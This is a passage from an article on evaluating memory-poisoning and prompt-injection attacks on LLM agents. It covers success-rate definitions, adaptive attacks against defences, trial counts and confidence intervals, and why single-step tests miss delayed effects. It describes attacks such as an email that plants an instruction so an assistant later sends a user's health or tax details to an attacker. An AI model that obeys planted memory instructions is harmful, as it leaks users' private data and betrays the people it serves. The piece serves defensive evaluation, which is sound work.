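| End-to-end harm | AgentPoison | 30 of 100 requests went to billing | 30% |
| All retrieved examples planted | AgentPoison | 20 of 100 requests | 20% |

A paper about the attack could report 80% and the company selling the system could report 30%, and both would be accurate. For an operator, the most useful figure is usually end-to-end harm, minus the 3% that went to billing without the attack. The other measures help explain that figure.

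The same thing happens in real experiments. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) placed one malicious instruction in a tool's output and followed agents through their later tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna and A-MEM, a memory system that stores linked notes, at least part of the instruction entered memory in 98.9% of runs. The agent retrieved it in 89.8% of later tasks and carried it out in 23.4% of those, or 21.0% of all later tasks. But 45.7% of runs contained at least one harmful task.

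If the planted text causes all the harm, the overall rate of harm should equal the retrieval rate times the rate of harm after retrieval. Here the product, 0.898 × 0.234, matches the overall rate of 21.0%, and the two also match for the other four memory systems in the study. In AgentPoison's results, they were sometimes far apart, which suggested that ordinary errors were being counted as successful attacks.

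The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two systems. The attack affected 15.3% of later tasks and 16.7% of runs with the memory system Letta, compared with 7.8% of tasks and 24.7% of runs with another, Graphiti. Letta keeps a core memory in every prompt, so an instruction that gets into it can probably affect one task after another, while Graphiti's failures were spread over more runs. The share of runs is the more useful measure for an operator who worries about even a single data leak. That share also depends on how many tasks each run contains, since each task gives the attack another chance.

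### An attacker who knows the defence

A defence that stops a known attack may fail once the attacker adapts to it. *Hidden in Memory* tested a system prompt that an automatic search had refined to stop assistants from saving memories planted in documents. With this prompt, Kimi K2.6 saved 6.2% of the false memories about preferences and beliefs, down from 95%. When the researchers let their attack program see the defended prompt and rewrite its attack template, the share rose to 64.6%. On GPT-5.5, the new template raised the share from 1.2% to 15.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saved none of these memories under either attack, so a result for one model doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

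Adapting the attack to a known defence didn't always make it more effective. Against a simpler warning on GPT-5.4, the adapted template planted 56% of the memories meant to change an agent's actions, while the original planted 83.5%, because the search had found a worse template. An evaluator should run both attacks, report the higher rate, and state how much effort went into the search.

An attack should also be scored on different cases from those used to tune it. Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) did this in *Trojan Hippo*, which tests an attack that hides an instruction in one email to a user's email assistant. The assistant saves the instruction, and when the user later mentions a sensitive subject such as health or tax, it sends the details to the attacker. The researchers ran a separate search for each combination of subject, memory design and defence, then scored the best email on four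 conversations with new wording and names.

Without a defence, the attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the memory design. With memory switched off, it succeeded 5% of the time, so memory accounts for nearly all of the effect. One defence limited each memory to 80 characters, which still leaves room for a short instruction. The limit lowered the success rate from 85% to 30% when the assistant searched chunks of old conversations, but left it at 85% when the assistant kept its own list of memories.

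Yang and colleagues also tuned their attack to each memory system. With Letta, tuning tripled the share of later tasks affected, from 15.3% to 46.3%. The increase came mostly from what the agent did after retrieval, where the rate of harm rose from 23.6% to 64.1%. The share of runs in which the text entered memory fell slightly, from 98.9% to 95.7%, so an evaluator who measured only storage would have judged the tuned attack weaker.

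### The cost to honest users

A single average can hide how badly a defence disrupts particular tasks. The strictest defence that Piet and colleagues tested blocks outgoing email in any session that has involved untrusted content, including memories saved after the assistant read such content. By design, it reduces the attack's success to zero. With Gemini and searchable memory, the average success rate on seven types of ordinary task fell from 99% to 71% because two types that involve sending email stopped working altogether. The other five worked about as well as before.

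The researchers also report the harmonic mean, which exposes this kind of failure:

harmonic mean = 7 / (1/u₁ + 1/u₂ + … + 1/u₇)

Each u is the success rate on one type of task. If any of these rates falls to zero, the harmonic mean does too, as happened here. Listing the rate for each type of task gives an operator more information than the harmonic mean does.

The ordinary requests should include some that resemble the attack. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) cites a detector that was accurate in evaluation but almost always flagged honest use as an attack when it followed the same pattern as one. For the health agent, these requests could include questions about patient files that really were merged.

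### How many trials are enough

If an attack succeeds in 27 of 30 trials, the measured rate is 90%, but another 30 trials would probably give a different figure. The usual shortcut for the margin of error gives 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 30) = 10.7 points, or a range of 79% to 101%, even though a rate can't exceed 100%. Calculating the range directly is better when there are few trials and the rate is near 0% or 100%.

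If the true success rate is p, the chance of 27 or more successes is

P(27 or more) = Σ C(30, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)³⁰⁻ⁱ, for i = 27 to 30

C(30, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 30 trials succeed. If the true success rate p is 73.5%, the chance of 27 or more successes is only 2.5%, and lower rates make it smaller still. If p is 97.9%, the chance of 27 or fewer successes is also 2.5%, and higher rates make it smaller. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 73% to 98%. Thirty trials are too few to distinguish an attack that works three times in four from one that almost always works. With 270 successes in 300 trials, the interval narrows to about 86% to 93%.

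A measured success rate of zero needs the same care. If an attack's true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on p of 9.5% for 30 trials and 1% for 300. Piet and colleagues report success rates in steps of 5 percentage points, which fits 20 scored cases, or four for each of five subjects. Without a proof for the defence, a measured 0% on 20 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

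These calculations assume independent trials, but requests that face the same planted record are not independent. In one test, Yang and colleagues measured about 700 later tasks, but these came from only 93 runs with one planted instruction each, so the uncertainty is closer to that of 93 trials than 700. Repeating the whole attack from a fresh copy of the store adds more information than sending more requests to the same copy.

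### Settings that change the result

The memory's existing contents may matter more than anything else. Yang and colleagues repeated one of their tests after adding about 48 earlier conversations to each memory. In Letta, the share of later tasks that retrieved the planted text fell from 56% to 8%, and the share affected fell from about 15% to zero. With a tuned attack and an empty memory, Letta had the highest share of affected tasks of the five systems, but it had the lowest when its memory held the earlier conversations. A-MEM and Memora also retrieved the text much less often, but the attack still affected about 5% of later tasks.

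A realistic test therefore needs a realistic store, so Wang and colleagues started each of their agents with 2,000 ordinary records. Because the total alone isn't enough, an evaluator should also report how many legitimate records could be retrieved for the same requests as the malicious ones. Sunil and colleagues, for example, included two legitimate records about the victim.

Retrieving more examples (a larger k) helped the attacker in Sunil and colleagues' experiments but weakened some attacks in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The evaluator should therefore test with the k that the real system uses, then with one smaller value and one larger.

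A system needs to be tested again when its model changes. Piet and colleagues tested GPT-5 with attack emails that had been tuned for GPT-5-mini. With searchable conversations, the attack's success rate fell only from 80% to 70%, but with Mem0, which extracts facts before saving, it fell from 85% to 0%. The 0% result doesn't show that GPT-5 with Mem0 is safe, because the researchers didn't tune new emails against that combination.

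Studies disagree about whether attacks weaken over time. In *Trojan Hippo*, the success rate did not decline steadily as the number of harmless sessions between planting and use rose from 0 to 100. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) also found that a poisoned memory can still work after many harmless interactions. In *MemoryDojo*, however, the attack affected fewer tasks after longer delays in four of the five memory systems. Testing a system immediately after planting, after 10 tasks and after 100 would show which pattern it follows.

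The order of those harmless sessions can matter more than their number. Piet and colleagues shuffled the same 100 conversations 20 times. Across the shuffles, the success rate had a standard deviation of 43 points with searchable memory and 33 points when the assistant kept the conversation history in its prompt. A test with only one order could therefore give almost any result, and even the average of 20 shuffles has a margin of error of about 19 points for searchable memory (1.96 × 43 / √20).

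### What single-step tests miss

A common way to test an agent is to show it malicious text and see whether it misbehaves immediately. For attacks on memory, this test can make a more harmful attack look safer because it misses the effect on later tasks. When Yang and colleagues tuned their attack to Mem0, the share of agents that misbehaved in the session where they read the text fell from 21.0% to 9.7%, but the share of later tasks affected rose from 7.9% to 21.0%.

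*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for attacks that take several steps. It has 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments and covers five kinds of attack, including memory poisoning. One experiment compared a single message telling the agent to carry out a malicious task with a series of messages that lead up to the task through plausible intermediate steps.

| Model | One message (%) | Several steps (%) |
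|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0 | 43.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A tester who tried only the single message on GPT-5.1 would have found the model almost immune. Comparing that message with the longer series isn't entirely fair, because the message followed a standard pattern while the attack program tailored the series to each task. But in a separate experiment, allowing more steps raised attack success more than allowing more rounds of rewriting did, so the number of steps probably matters too.

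A system that resists these injected tasks can still be vulnerable to memory poisoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all of them, but memory poisoning succeeded against it 38.8% of the time. A defence can also work much better against injected tasks than against memory poisoning. On GPT-5.1, a classifier trained to spot malicious instructions cut the success rate of injected tasks from 21.5% to 2.8%, but that of memory poisoning only from 51.3% to 38.5%. AgentLAB's poisoned memories are mostly false user preferences, so success rates could differ for planted worked examples.

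Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina followed 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory, according to an article in Stuff republished from The Conversation. The attacks were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. Under the last two, agents could pass checks of each individual step until the effects appeared in later interactions. An agent could also look more suspicious at one stage and less suspicious at the next before the attack took effect, so one clean check after a suspicious event is weak evidence that the attack has failed. The article gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often single-step checks miss an attack.

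### Signs of a weak evaluation

A reader can spot many weak evaluations without rerunning them:

- The success rate has no stated denominator. "80% success" could refer to attempts, requests, retrieved records or whole runs.
- The system often gave the attacker's answer before the attack, as may have happened in one of the ICLAttack tests.
- The authors draw conclusions about behaviour but measured only retrieval, as in *MemoryGraft*.
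- The store was empty or held mostly the attacker's records.
- The defence let nothing bad through because it let nothing through at all, like the filter that Sunil and colleagues ran with GPT-4o-mini.
- A detector's results include the attacks it caught but not its false alarms.
- The attacks are older than the defence, and nobody tried to adapt them.
- The percentages don't fit the number of trials. With 50 trials, every rate must be a multiple of 2%, so a reported 6.67% means that some trials are missing or that the description of the test is wrong.
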